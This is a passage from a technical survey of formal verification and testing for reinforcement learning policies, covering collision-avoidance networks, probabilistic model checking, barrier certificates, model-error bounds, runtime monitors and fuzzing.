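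3. They kept only the earlier states in which the networks would really give that advisory.
4. They repeated this from the states they had kept. If none remain, nothing leads to that collision. If some lie beyond 60,760 feet, there is a complete path from a normal encounter to a collision.

The third step rounds the states to a grid, initially with spacings of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, and runs the network once for each grid cell instead of using bounds on the networks. A proof by this method therefore applies to a modified system that rounds its inputs before running the networks. When the search finds a path to a collision, Bak and Tran replay it with the original networks. If the original system avoids the collision, they make the grid finer and search again.

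The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the original networks also led to collisions. In one case, a slow aircraft received a turn advisory as soon as the intruder came into range, but could not get out of the way in time. In another, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turned it back into danger. In a third, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. These angles describe the same direction but are far apart as network inputs.

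Bak and Tran then looked for conditions under which the system is safe, and proved that the rounded system has no collisions at own speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. Even the lowest of these speeds, about 1,100 kilometres per hour, is faster than an airliner cruises. They also found a collision in the original system at 964.1 feet per second, just below that range.

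The favourable assumptions strengthen the counterexamples, because the collisions happen even without sensor noise or a slow pilot. The same assumptions limit the proof, which does not cover an intruder that turns.

Bak and Tran also tested how well random simulation would have found these failures. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters under the same assumptions, first without relative vertical motion and then with it.

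| | Without vertical motion | With vertical motion |
|---|---|---|
| Average collisions per 1.5 million runs | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Highest own speed in a simulated collision | 452.3 ft/s | 343.0 ft/s |
| Highest own speed in a collision found by backward search | 881.6 ft/s | 964.1 ft/s |

Without vertical motion, about one run in 88,000 ended in a collision, and with it, about one in 21 million. In nearly all the simulated collisions without vertical motion, the own aircraft was slow (133 feet per second on average) and the intruder was fast (998 feet per second). Someone who saw only these runs might wrongly conclude that the system is safe above 500 feet per second.

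Earlier simulations by other researchers had put the probability of a near collision at about 1 in 10,000. Those simulations included sensor noise, so they could not show whether the noise or the policy was responsible. Evaluations of such systems also tend to compare the number of collisions with and without the system. A good average can hide cases like the second one above, where the system causes a collision that would not otherwise have happened.

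### Computing the probability of failure

Many environments and policies are random, so some risk of failure may be unavoidable. If the environment model is an MDP with a finite number of states, probabilistic model checking can calculate how large that risk is.

An MDP leaves one thing open, the choice of action. Once the policy fills that in, the result is a Markov chain, in which each state leads to the next with a fixed probability:

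P_π(s′ | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a).

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. In an example from Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, the policy moves up with probability 0.3, and moving up leads to a certain state with probability 0.2. The chain therefore moves to that state with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. Write p_k(s) for the probability of a failure within k steps of state s. It is 1 if s is already a failure state. Otherwise p₀(s) = 0, and

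p_k(s) = Σ P_π(s′ | s) · p_{k−1}(s′),

summed over all next states s′. For the cart beside the drop, ten steps of this calculation give 0.001 or 0.096, depending on which chance of slipping the analyst wrote into the model. The method assumes that every transition probability is correct.

Gross and Spieker build the chain outwards from the starting state, running the policy in each state they reach to get its action probabilities. They then pass the chain to Storm, an established model checker. Because they only run the network, its size hardly matters. The method requires a policy without memory and discrete states and actions. They applied it to simplified games, with policies trained by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO produces stochastic policies, which choose their actions at random with learned probabilities. An older shortcut was to assume that such a policy always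 takes its most likely action.

| Game | Probability computed | States | Shortcut | Actual policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Crossing the road safely | 496 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Avoidance | Collision within 100 steps | 15,625 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Crazy Climber | Ever hitting a falling object | 40,960 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The Crazy Climber policy is certain to fail, but it appears perfectly safe under the shortcut of turning off its randomness. The safety question has no time limit, so even a small chance of a bad move becomes a near certainty when repeated often enough. Evaluating a policy without its randomness can therefore give a result that doesn't hold for the policy in use. The exact check took about 22 minutes, compared with two and a half for the shortcut, because random actions make five times as many states reachable.

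### Continuous states and interval MDPs

A pendulum has infinitely many angles, so no one can list its states. Bacci and Parker, in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), grouped the states into a finite number of boxes. They studied policies that always take the same action in the same state but whose actuators sometimes fail, for example by ignoring a command with a known probability. They split each box until the policy takes a single action in each part, then calculated a box that contains every state the action could lead to. The boxes form an ordinary MDP in which the choice at each step is which part of a box the system is in. Assuming the worst choice every time gives an upper bound on the probability that the system fails.

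This does not work directly for a stochastic policy, whose action probabilities can differ at every point in a box. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) therefore uses an interval MDP. Like an ordinary MDP, it has a finite set of states and a choice of actions in each, but each possible transition has an interval [a, b] of possible probabilities, with 0 < a ≤ b ≤ 1, rather than a single probability. Impossible transitions have probability 0.

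To build one, Bacci and Parker calculate the lowest and highest probability with which the policy takes each action anywhere in a region. They then solve for the worst case over all parts of the region and all probabilities between these bounds. They prove that the true probability of failure within k steps, from any state in a region, is at most this worst case.

The bound can be much higher than the true risk of a crash. Suppose a policy accelerates with a probability of 0.02 in some states of a region and 0.05 in the others. Accelerating causes a crash, and braking keeps the car in the region. Over seven steps, the interval MDP gives a bound of 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 0.30. If the car stays among the states where the probability is 0.02, the true risk is about 0.13. Splitting the region would narrow the interval but add states to the interval MDP.

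In Bacci and Parker's results for adaptive cruise control, the bound on one policy's probability of a crash over seven steps ranged from 0.62 to 0.031, depending on the shapes of the regions and how finely they were split. The looser bound took 29 minutes to compute and the tighter one about two and a half hours. Both are correct upper bounds, so a reader who saw only the looser one might reject a policy whose crash probability is at least 20 times lower than that bound. For a bouncing ball, they proved a failure probability of exactly zero over 20 steps. For an inverted pendulum, the bound was 0.057 over six steps and took more than an hour to compute. The horizons are generally the longest they could check in three hours.

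Both studies assume that the environment's response to each action is known and not random. In the first, all the randomness comes from the faults, whose probabilities the analyst must supply, and in the second it comes from the policy.

### Certificates that hold for all time

Reachability analysis and interval MDPs cover a limited number of steps, and their errors tend to grow with each one. A certificate avoids these problems. It is a function of the state that satisfies a few inequalities, each involving at most one step of the closed loop. Together, the inequalities imply that the system stays safe at every later step.

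A barrier certificate is a function B with three properties:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state x;
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x;
- if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(g(x)) ≤ 0.

The system starts where B is zero or negative, and no step can take it to where B is positive, so it never reaches an unsafe state. For the hovering drone, B(x) = x² − 1 works. It is at most 0 when the error is at most 1 metre and above 3 when the error exceeds 2 metres. The third property also holds, because an error of at most 1 metre shrinks to at most 0.5 metres after one step. This short algebraic proof covers all future time, whereas interval arithmetic failed after two seconds.

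A Lyapunov function V instead proves that the system settles at a target state x*. V must be continuous, zero at x* and positive everywhere else, and it must fall at every step, so that V(g(x)) < V(x) for all x other than x*. For the drone, V(x) = x² falls to a quarter of its value each second. If the inequality holds only in some region around the target, the conclusion covers only starting states from which the system stays in that region.

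The inequalities are hard to check by hand for a neural policy. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* how to treat the check as an open-loop problem. They combine the policy, the dynamics and V into one function, V(g(x)) − V(x), and use α,β-CROWN to prove that it is negative throughout a box of states. They allow a small tolerance at the target, where the difference is zero.

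Finding a certificate is usually harder than checking one. A common method is to train a second neural network as a candidate, look for states that violate the inequalities, add them to the training data and repeat. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes a way to combine training and checking. The method calculates the training loss over whole sets of states with guaranteed bounds, so a loss of zero proves that the certificate is valid. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, give a condition that holds exactly when a ReLU network is a valid barrier certificate, so a tool can use it to refute invalid candidates as well as confirm valid ones.

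A policy can be safe even if a proposed certificate for it is refuted. Suppose gusts of wind can move the drone by up to 0.6 metres each second. An error of 1 metre could then become 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 metres, so x² − 1 is no longer a barrier. However, x² − 1.44 is a barrier, because an error of 1.2 metres becomes at most 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 metres. A certificate's inequalities must hold for every disturbance the system will meet, and a gust that moves the drone by 1.5 metres could invalidate any guarantee that it stays within 2 metres.

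Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, used an argument of this kind for a medical controller. Vancomycin is an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood is too high. A neural network, trained on examples of doses rather than by reinforcement learning, chooses a dose every 12 hours. Sirman and colleagues wanted to prove that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit C_safe, however many doses the patient receives. They reduced this to one inequality about a single dose. For every current concentration c up to C_safe,

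c + K·f(c) ≤ C_safe,

where f(c) is the dose the network chooses and K is the peak rise in concentration per unit of dose, calculated from how fast the patient absorbs and eliminates the drug and from the volume it spreads through. What is already in the blood only declines between doses, so if the inequality holds, the total stays within the limit until the next dose. The same argument then applies again.

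The inequality is linear in the dose, so Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, can check it for the network. Sirman and colleagues proved the rest in Rocq, a proof assistant that checks each logical step by computer. The Rocq proof uses Marabou's answer as an axiom, so a bug in Marabou could still invalidate the result.

The inequality limits only overdoses. A network that never gave any drug would satisfy it, so it does not show that the patient will recover. The proof also requires doses far enough apart for each one to peak before the next, and it treats the body as a single well-mixed volume that clears the drug at a rate proportional to its concentration. More accurate models of vancomycin divide the body into several compartments. Sirman and colleagues chose the simpler one because it made the proof manageable.

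## Proofs about the environment model, and what follows when it is wrong

An analyst can also prove properties of the environment model alone, before anyone trains a policy. A model checker can search over all possible choices of action, not just one policy's, and compute the highest and lowest probability of failure that any policy could have.

### Checking every policy at once

Write h_k(s) for the highest probability of a failure within k steps of state s. The calculation starts from the same values as the one for a single policy, but uses the worst action at each step:

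h_k(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · h_{k−1}(s′).

Using the best action instead gives the lowest probability. The result covers neural networks of any size, policies with memory and policies that act at random, because none of them can do worse than taking the worst action every time. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) gives examples of claims a tool can check this way, including that a robot enters a hazardous location at most 1.5 times on average in its first 20 steps, whatever strategy it follows.

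| Result in the model | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Even the highest probability is within the limit | No policy needs checking in this model |
| Even the lowest probability is over the limit | No amount of training will produce a safe policy |
| The limit lies between the two | The policy needs its own check, or the trainer must restrict its actions |

Suppose the cart beside the drop can fall only by slipping. With the simulator's figures, its highest failure probability under any policy is then 0.001 over 10 moves, so every policy is within the limit of 0.01. Over 1,000 moves the maximum rises to 0.095, because a policy could drive the cart back and forth along the edge. If the cart can also steer over the drop, the maximum is 1. Most environments allow some policy whose actions lead directly to a crash, so a low maximum usually means that the environment has a built-in safeguard, such as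 a guard rail or a speed limiter.

The lowest probability of failure is often zero, because a robot that never moves never falls. It is more useful to calculate the highest probability with which any policy can reach the goal without failing on the way. If the edge were the only route across the real floor, that probability would be 0.904 for the cart. No training could then meet a requirement of 0.99, and the engineers would have to change the cart or the floor. A probability above the requirement would not prove that a robot can meet it, because the calculation assumes that the policy observes the full state. A robot with only a blurred camera image might be unable to carry out the safe policy that the calculation finds.

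When some policies are safe and others are not, the designer can use the model checker's results to restrict the policy's actions. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield, which assigns each state a set of permitted actions. The designer computes the shield from a safety requirement and a model of only the safety-relevant parts of the environment, which keeps the computation manageable.

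*Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (2019) tests this idea on simulated road crossings. Once model checking had restricted the actions, even a policy that chose at random among the allowed actions was safe. A policy trained within the same restrictions collected as much reward as an unrestricted one, which crossed fastest but missed the safety target. The restricted policies had no collisions in 10,000 runs, but the guarantee was only for a 0.9999 probability of avoiding a collision. With a collision probability of 0.0001, 10,000 runs would pass without a collision about 37% of the time, so the test could not confirm the guarantee.

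### Checking the reward

An analyst can also ask whether every policy that maximises the reward is safe. This takes three steps:

1. Compute the best achievable return from each state.
2. Delete every action that does not achieve it. The policies that remain are the optimal ones.
3. Compute the highest failure probability among them.

Suppose the penalty for a fall were 30 instead of 1,000. On the real floor, the expected total penalty would then be about 12 for the edge route and 14 for the detour, so the optimal policy would take the edge and fall with a probability of 0.096. The check would reveal this before training. Passing the check is weaker evidence, because training rarely finds an exactly optimal policy and a slightly worse one may be unsafe.

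*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a penalty for unsafe states that is large enough to make the reward-maximising policy the best safe one:

r_max / (p · γⁿ · (1 − γ)),

where r_max is the largest reward for one step and p is the probability of the least likely path of n steps. No policy can collect more than r_max / (1 − γ) in total. If an unsafe policy reaches an unsafe state within n steps with probability at least p, its expected penalty cancels everything it could have gained. The penalty can be enormous. With r_max = 1, γ = 0.99, n = 10 and p = 0.0001, it is about 1.1 million. It also depends on the model: if the model omits a rare path to failure, p is too high and the penalty too small.

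Gross and Spieker point out that rewards cannot express complex safety requirements, such as those about the order and timing of events, and conclude that trained policies still need model checking. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) expresses requirements as obligations in a formal logic instead of as rewards. One of its algorithms checks at design time whether an agent has the right obligations, and another modifies a policy to meet them. The examples include small grid worlds.

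These checks cannot detect errors in the model itself. The cart's original reward passes in both the simulator's model and an accurate one, because each model's optimal policy stays within the limit in that model. But the policy that is optimal in the simulator's model is unsafe on the real floor.

### How much a model error can matter

To apply a result from the model to the real system, an analyst needs a limit on how wrong the model is. Let e be the model error, the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the real system give to the same set of next states, over all states and actions. For the cart, e is 0.01 − 0.0001 = 0.0099. Now run the same policy in the model and in reality, from the same starting state:

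1. While the two copies are in the same state, the policy takes the same action in both.
2. The two sets of next-state probabilities overlap by at least 1 − e. The analyst can therefore pair up the random outcomes so that both copies move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − e.
3. Over H steps, the copies stay together throughout with probability at least (1 − e)^H.
4. As long as they stay together, either both have failed or neither has. The two failure probabilities can therefore differ by at most the chance that the copies separate, which is 1 − (1 − e)^H.

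This is never more than H·e, because each step adds at most e. Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove a bound of this form for any event over a fixed number of steps. The bound holds for every policy, so it also limits the error in the highest and lowest failure probabilities.

For the cart's 10 moves, H·e is 0.099 and the exact expression gives 0.0947. The true gap is 0.0946. The bound is almost exact here because the simulator errs in the same direction on every move, understating the chance of a fall. The simulator gives a total chance of 0.001, so guaranteeing the limit of 0.01 requires a gap of at most 0.009. The model error would then have to be at most about 0.0009, roughly a tenth of the actual error.

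Longer runs need far more accurate models.

| Steps | Largest gap if e = 0.0009 | Model error needed for a gap of 0.009 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.0009 |
| 100 | 0.086 | 0.00009 |
| 1,000 | 0.59 | 0.000009 |
| 10,000 | 0.9999 | 0.0000009 |

A controller that acts 20 times a second takes 10,000 steps in just over eight minutes. By then the bound on the difference between the two failure probabilities is 1, and no two probabilities can differ by more than that.

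No proof can improve the bound in general, because Bian and Abate construct a system that reaches it exactly for any number of steps. For a particular system, the actual error can be much smaller than the bound, since model errors may cancel out or the policy may correct for them. In one of their examples, a model with a finite number of states replaces a continuous weather model. The bound on the error in the probability of two consecutive rainy days within the next three was 0.003, and the actual error was 0.0004.

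The definition of model error also matters. Some definitions compare only the probabilities of reaching whole groups of similar states, which Bian and Abate show is too weak. They construct a series of states in which each state is almost identical to its neighbours, but the first and last behave in opposite ways. A definition that treats the whole series as one group rates two systems as nearly identical even if one always enters the series at the first state and the other at the last. Within two steps, one system is certain to reach a target state and the other never does.

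When the dynamics are continuous, e can be large even if the model is nearly right. For example, if a model predicts that a robot will stop at exactly 1.00 metres and it stops at 1.01, the predicted and actual states do not overlap, so e is 1. Analysts can instead measure the distance between the states, but they then need a limit on how quickly the outcome changes with the state, because one centimetre can determine whether a robot beside a drop falls.

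### The simulation lemma

The corresponding result for rewards is the simulation lemma. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, used it to determine when an algorithm that learns a model by exploring has tried the actions in a state often enough to rely on its estimates. They proved that every policy's return over T steps in the learned model is within ε of its true value if every transition probability and average reward is accurate to within a constant times (ε/(N·T·G))², where N is the number of states and G is the largest possible return. The number of visits to each state their proof requires grows with the fourth power of N·T·G/ε, so halving ε takes 16 times as many visits.

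A later form of the lemma uses the discount factor γ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model has the right reward function, a policy's return in the model differs from its true return by at most γe/(1 − γ)². Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found that this overstates the problem. The usual proof assumes that the model can misplace a fresh share e of the probability at every step, which eventually adds up to more than all of it. By tracking the overlap instead, as in the derivation above, they obtained

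1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − e)),

and showed that no smaller bound is possible. The table gives both bounds for a model error of 0.01.

| Discount factor γ | Largest possible return | Older bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 50 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

At γ = 0.999, the older bound is ten times the largest possible return. The new bound is informative, but it still allows the model's estimate of the return to be off by as much as 91% of that maximum.

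Lobel and Parr also bound how much worse a policy that is optimal in the model can be in reality than the true optimum. The loss is at most the sum of the model's errors about the two policies. For the cart, the simulator's cost for the detour is correct and its cost for the edge is 94 too low, so the limit is 94. Taking the edge instead of the detour loses 105 − 14 = 91, just within that limit.

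### Why average accuracy is not enough

These bounds use the largest error over all states and actions, which developers can rarely measure. They usually measure a simulator's average error on recorded data instead. A low average is much weaker evidence, because training can favor policies that exploit the simulator's errors.

A policy's return in the simulator is its true return plus the simulator's error for that policy. Training selects for the highest total, so it favours policies whose returns the simulator overestimates. Suppose many policies are equally good, and the simulator's errors for them are random and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. The average error is zero for a policy picked in advance, but it rises to about 3.2 points for the policy with the highest simulated return out of 1,000, and to about 4.9 for the highest out of a million,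 so a more thorough search makes the overestimate worse.

The errors that matter can also be rare in the data. Suppose a test set covers 1,000 combinations of state and action equally often. The simulator is exact for 999 of them, but for the last it gives a crash a probability of 0 when the true probability is 0.5. The average error is 0.0005, which is below the 0.0009 required for the cart. Yet a policy that uses this combination in every run will crash half the time, and training will lead to such a policy if the combination lies on a shortcut.

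*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) quantifies the problem using a coverage constant κ. If no combination of state and action is more than κ times as frequent under the policy as in the data, the model's average error under the policy is at most κ times its average error on the data. In the example, a policy that uses the faulty combination once every 10 moves has a κ of at least 100, so the average error per move could be 0.05 instead of 0.0005. If the policy visits a situation that the data never includes, no finite κ exists and there is no guarantee.

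This makes it hard to collect the right data in advance, because nobody knows which states the policy will visit until it has been trained. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version of the simulation lemma that accounts for this effect. Its bound has one term for the model's error on the data and another for the difference between the policy under evaluation and the policy that collected the data.

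Dann and colleagues tested how much this matters on four control tasks, using the physics simulator MuJoCo in place of the real world. The baseline method collected data with a reward-seeking policy over a million steps and fitted a model to predict that data accurately. It then trained a new policy only in the learned model. When tested in MuJoCo, the new policy failed to achieve meaningful performance in three of the four tasks.

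Their own method rewards the data-collecting policy for finding situations where the learned model is wrong, then corrects the model in those situations. Policies trained in the resulting models came close to the best possible performance on all four tasks. The two methods also fit their models differently, so the improvement may not come entirely from better data.

In a separate test on a pendulum, the method raised the model's average error from 0.055 to 0.076 but cut the error in the most sensitive states from 0.178 to 0.081. Someone who compared the models by average error would have chosen the wrong one. However, the method deliberately sends the system into situations that the model predicts badly, which is harmless in MuJoCo but could damage a physical robot.

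Dann and colleagues extend their framework to reward models, which developers train to predict human preferences. A policy can exploit errors in these models in the same way.

### Proving safety for a set of environments

One remedy is to prove the property for every environment in a set instead of for a single model. At each step, the calculation uses the worst transition probabilities in the set:

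p_k(s) = max over P in the set of Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · p_{k−1}(s′).

If the set consists of a range for each probability, the model is an interval MDP. The intervals here describe what the analyst does not know about the environment, whereas Bacci and Parker used them to describe a policy's random choices. Existing tools can do the calculation. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the model checker Storm, covers interval MDPs.

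The ranges can come from data. If the cart makes 1,000 moves along the real edge without slipping, the chance of a slip per move is below 0.003 with 95% confidence. The worst-case probability of a fall over 10 moves is then 0.03, which is too high to approve the edge route. After 3,000 moves without a slip, it drops to 0.0099, just within the limit. On the actual floor, where the slip chance is 0.01, 3,000 moves would produce about 30 slips, so the error would be obvious.

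Training on the worst case also counteracts the preference for optimistic errors. The trainer would choose the edge over the detour only if the data showed that the chance of a slip was below about 0.0004, which would take about 7,500 moves without a slip. A policy can no longer gain from a gap in the data, because a gap widens the range and makes the worst case worse.

The method has several costs:

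- **Data.** A model with 10,000 combinations of state and action has at least that many ranges. At 95% confidence each, about 500 would miss the true value. To be 95% confident in all of them at once, the analyst needs about four times as much data for each.
- **Caution.** The calculation can pick a different worst case at every step and in every state, although a real floor is usually either wet or dry for the whole run. The result may rule out policies that are safe in every environment that could really occur.
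- **Choosing the set.** Dann and colleagues note that robust methods often need a known set of possible dynamics, which is not available when the model itself is learned. If all the data comes from a dry floor, the ranges will be narrow and will not contain the value for a wet one.

### Checking that the model matches the system

A proof about a set of behaviours applies to a real system if every behaviour of the system belongs to the set. Engineers call this conformance. They test it by recording the real system and checking whether the model allows each recorded transition. If a drone's model includes a wind disturbance, they can enlarge the disturbance until the model accounts for every recorded flight. The larger disturbance makes the reachable sets grow faster, so a tool may no longer be able to prove a property that it could prove before.

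Conformance between two mathematical models can be proved. An algorithm finds which states of two finite models match to within a given error, and Bian and Abate's bound then limits how much the models' failure probabilities can differ. The algorithm's computing time grows with the seventh power of the number of states, so doubling the number of states can multiply it by 128. Conformance between a model and a physical system or large simulator can only be tested. A single recorded transition that the model does not allow disproves conformance, but matching transitions cannot prove it, however many are recorded.

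### Detecting a wrong model at run time

Conformance checks can continue while the system operates. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, combine such a check with a proof in a method called Justified Speculative Control. They start with a model that has two parts: differential equations for the physics and a controller that permits several actions in each state. A theorem prover, KeYmaera X, establishes that any sequence of permitted actions is safe. A further tool, ModelPlex, turns the model into two monitors:

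- The controller monitor checks whether the model permits a proposed action in the current state.
- The model monitor checks whether the equations could have produced the last observed change. If a car at speed v accelerates at a rate A for t seconds, for example, its new speed should be v + At.

Fulton and Platzer let the learning algorithm choose only actions proved safe under the environment model, as long as the last change in the environment fits that model. They prove that if the model is accurate, the system stays safe during training, whichever learning algorithm it uses. If the last change does not fit the model, the proof no longer shows which actions are safe, and the algorithm may choose any action.

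They tested the method on a simple simulation of adaptive cruise control, in which a car must follow another without hitting it or losing track of it. The table shows the results from 12,848 starting states after 100,000 training steps. In the disturbed version, a random error that the model did not allow for moved the cars 2 units closer together 5% of the time.

| Environment and method | Crashed | Fell behind | Followed steadily |
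|---|---|---|---|
| As modelled, with monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| As modelled, ordinary learning | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Disturbed, with monitors | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Disturbed, ordinary learning | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The monitors prevented every crash when the model was right and nearly all of them when it was slightly wrong. But the car fell behind from 96% of the starting states. The proof covers only collisions, so a car can satisfy it by dropping far back. Ordinary learning also did very badly on this task, so the comparison does not show how the monitors would affect a competent policy.

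A model monitor can detect an error only after it has affected the system, which may be too late. It also needs a tolerance, because sensor measurements never satisfy an equation exactly. Probabilistic models are even harder to monitor. One slip by the cart is compatible with a slip probability of either 0.0001 or 0.01 per move. Two slips in 200 moves would have a probability of about 0.0002 in the simulator, so they would be strong evidence against it, but by then the cart would have fallen twice. A useful monitor would have to measure something harmless that changes with the risk, such as how much the wheels lose grip.

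### Keeping several models

In later work, Fulton and Platzer (2019) let the system start with several candidate models. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* introduces verification-preserving model updates, which change a model and its safety proof together so that the new model has a valid proof. One update replaces an unknown braking force with a measured value. Another adds a disturbance to the equations and makes the controller more cautious to account for it. A third lets an obstacle move in a circle instead of standing still.

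While operating, the system takes only actions that are safe under every remaining candidate model, and it discards candidates that observations contradict. As the list shrinks, more actions become available. An active version of the algorithm favours actions that will distinguish between the candidates. In a cruise control test in which an unknown factor scaled the car's acceleration, this method had no crashes over 1,000 training episodes, compared with 204 for Justified Speculative Control.

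The safety proof assumes that one of the original candidate models is accurate. If none is, observations may eventually eliminate them all. The basic algorithm would then permit every action, because any action is trivially safe under every model on an empty list. A designer would need to add a fallback, such as stopping. A longer list is more likely to include an accurate model, but it also leaves fewer actions that are safe under all the candidates, and the proof requires at least one such action in every state. Fulton and Platzer translated the monitors into Python by hand for their experiments, and an error in that translation could also have invalidated the guarantee.

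The cart can rule out a wrong candidate only by taking an action that is safe under all the candidates and has a different result under the wrong one. Such an action may not exist. Suppose the edge is dry in one candidate and wet in the other. Only the detour is safe under both, and driving it gives no information about the edge. The cart will therefore keep taking the detour, even if the edge is dry, until someone tests the floor in another way.

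## Searching for policy failures in simulation

Unlike a proof, a test needs only a working simulator, so engineers can test policies and environments of any size. They can use random runs to estimate how often the policy fails. A directed search finds failures sooner, but it gives a failure rate only if the results are corrected for how the search chose its runs.

### How many clean runs are enough

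Suppose a policy fails in a fraction p of episodes. The probability that n independent episodes all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 0.05 once p exceeds about 3/n (ln 20 ≈ 3). After n episodes without a failure, an engineer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 3/n. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 episodes if none fail, or about 47,000 if exactly one does.

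The size of the network does not enter the calculation, but the claim has three conditions:

- **The policy stays fixed.** An engineer who retrains after a failure has a new policy, and the count starts again from zero. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* follows this rule: counterexamples go back into training, and verification then restarts from scratch.
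- **The starting states and disturbances come from one fixed distribution that matches actual use.** Clean runs on dry roads are no evidence about wet ones.
- **The simulator is correct.** The simulator for the cart beside the drop did not meet this condition.

Collecting enough failure-free episodes to support a low failure rate can be slow. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial self-driving truck's planner, which is not trained by reinforcement learning. In each simulated episode, another vehicle cut in ahead while random noise distorted the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The truck never collided in 2,000 episodes, which took 26 hours to run. This supports a collision rate of at most 0.15% under that noise. Lowering that bound to 1 in 10,000 would take more than 16 days of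 collision-free episodes at the same speed.

### Scenario optimisation

Scenario optimisation extends this reasoning to cases in which some runs fail and the analyst also uses the runs to fit a function. Singh and Easwaran (2024), in *PAS*, use it to find a region of states in which a policy usually behaves safely:

1. They run the policy N times. The simulator charges a cost for each step in an unsafe state, and a run counts as a violation if its total discounted cost exceeds a threshold α.
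2. They set aside the k runs that violate the threshold.
3. They use the remaining runs to fit a linear function with m parameters. The states where it is zero or positive form the region, which those runs should not leave.

The analyst then chooses a confidence level 1 − β and finds an ε that satisfies

C(k+m−1, k) · Σ C(N, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β,

where the sum runs from i = 0 to k+m−1 and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With confidence at least 1 − β, the cost that a new run collects within the region exceeds α with probability at most ε. The sum is the probability of seeing so few violations if the true rate were ε. The factor in front compensates for the freedom to discard runs. With no violations and one parameter, the condition becomes (1 − ε)^N ≤ β, the rule for clean episodes.

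Singh and Easwaran calculate ε with a shorter formula. For 10,000 runs, 100 violations and 99.999% confidence, it gives 0.016, compared with an observed violation rate of 0.01. But the shorter formula corresponds to a single parameter, and they used five for a navigation task. With five parameters, the full condition gives about 0.019.

In that task, the reported probability of safe behaviour was 0.997 for a well-trained policy and 0.333 for one trained for a fifth as long. Each step in the unsafe area carried a penalty of 10 and the threshold α was 20, so a run could spend two steps there and still count as safe. The fitted region also overlapped the unsafe states, which a proved barrier certificate would rule out.

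Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, calculate both a lower and an upper bound on the probability of a violation. They then train the policy further from starting states that tend to lead to the uncertain region between the two. For a simulated four-legged robot, this narrowed the range from 0.11–0.41 to 0.09–0.18, whereas the same amount of ordinary training ended at 0.20–0.45. They call it a "trivial assumption" that the sampled runs are representative of those in deployment, but for a policy trained in a simulator, this is usually the assumption most in doubt.

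### Directed search

*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) presents STARLA, a method that uses a genetic algorithm. It starts from a population of recorded episodes, uses a classifier to predict which are close to a fault, and alters the most promising ones over several generations. On Cart-Pole, where a cart must balance a pole without leaving its track, STARLA found 2,367 faulty episodes on average, compared with 1,789 for random testing with the same budget of 5,441 episodes. The advantage was modest, but the policy was so weak that it left the track in about a third of random episodes, and search is more useful when failures are rare.

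Fuzzing comes from software testing, where a program generates and alters inputs until something breaks. *MDPFuzz* (2021) applied it to sequential decisions. The tool keeps a pool of starting states, makes a small random change to one and runs the policy from there. It adds the changed state to the pool if the reward fell or the run passed through unfamiliar states. Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, found that a version without the check for unfamiliar states usually found more faults. They also found bugs in the original test code, including one task in which the pool held the final states of runs instead of their starting states.

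*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared five fuzzers and random testing, running each for 12 hours on the same policies. The table shows four methods on BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot on rough ground, and CARLA, a driving simulator. QDFuzz searches for failures that differ from one another, and SeqDivFuzz stops runs that resemble earlier ones. The last column counts groups of similar crashes.

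| Method | BipedalWalker crashes | Share of episodes | CARLA crashes | Share of episodes | Groups of CARLA crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
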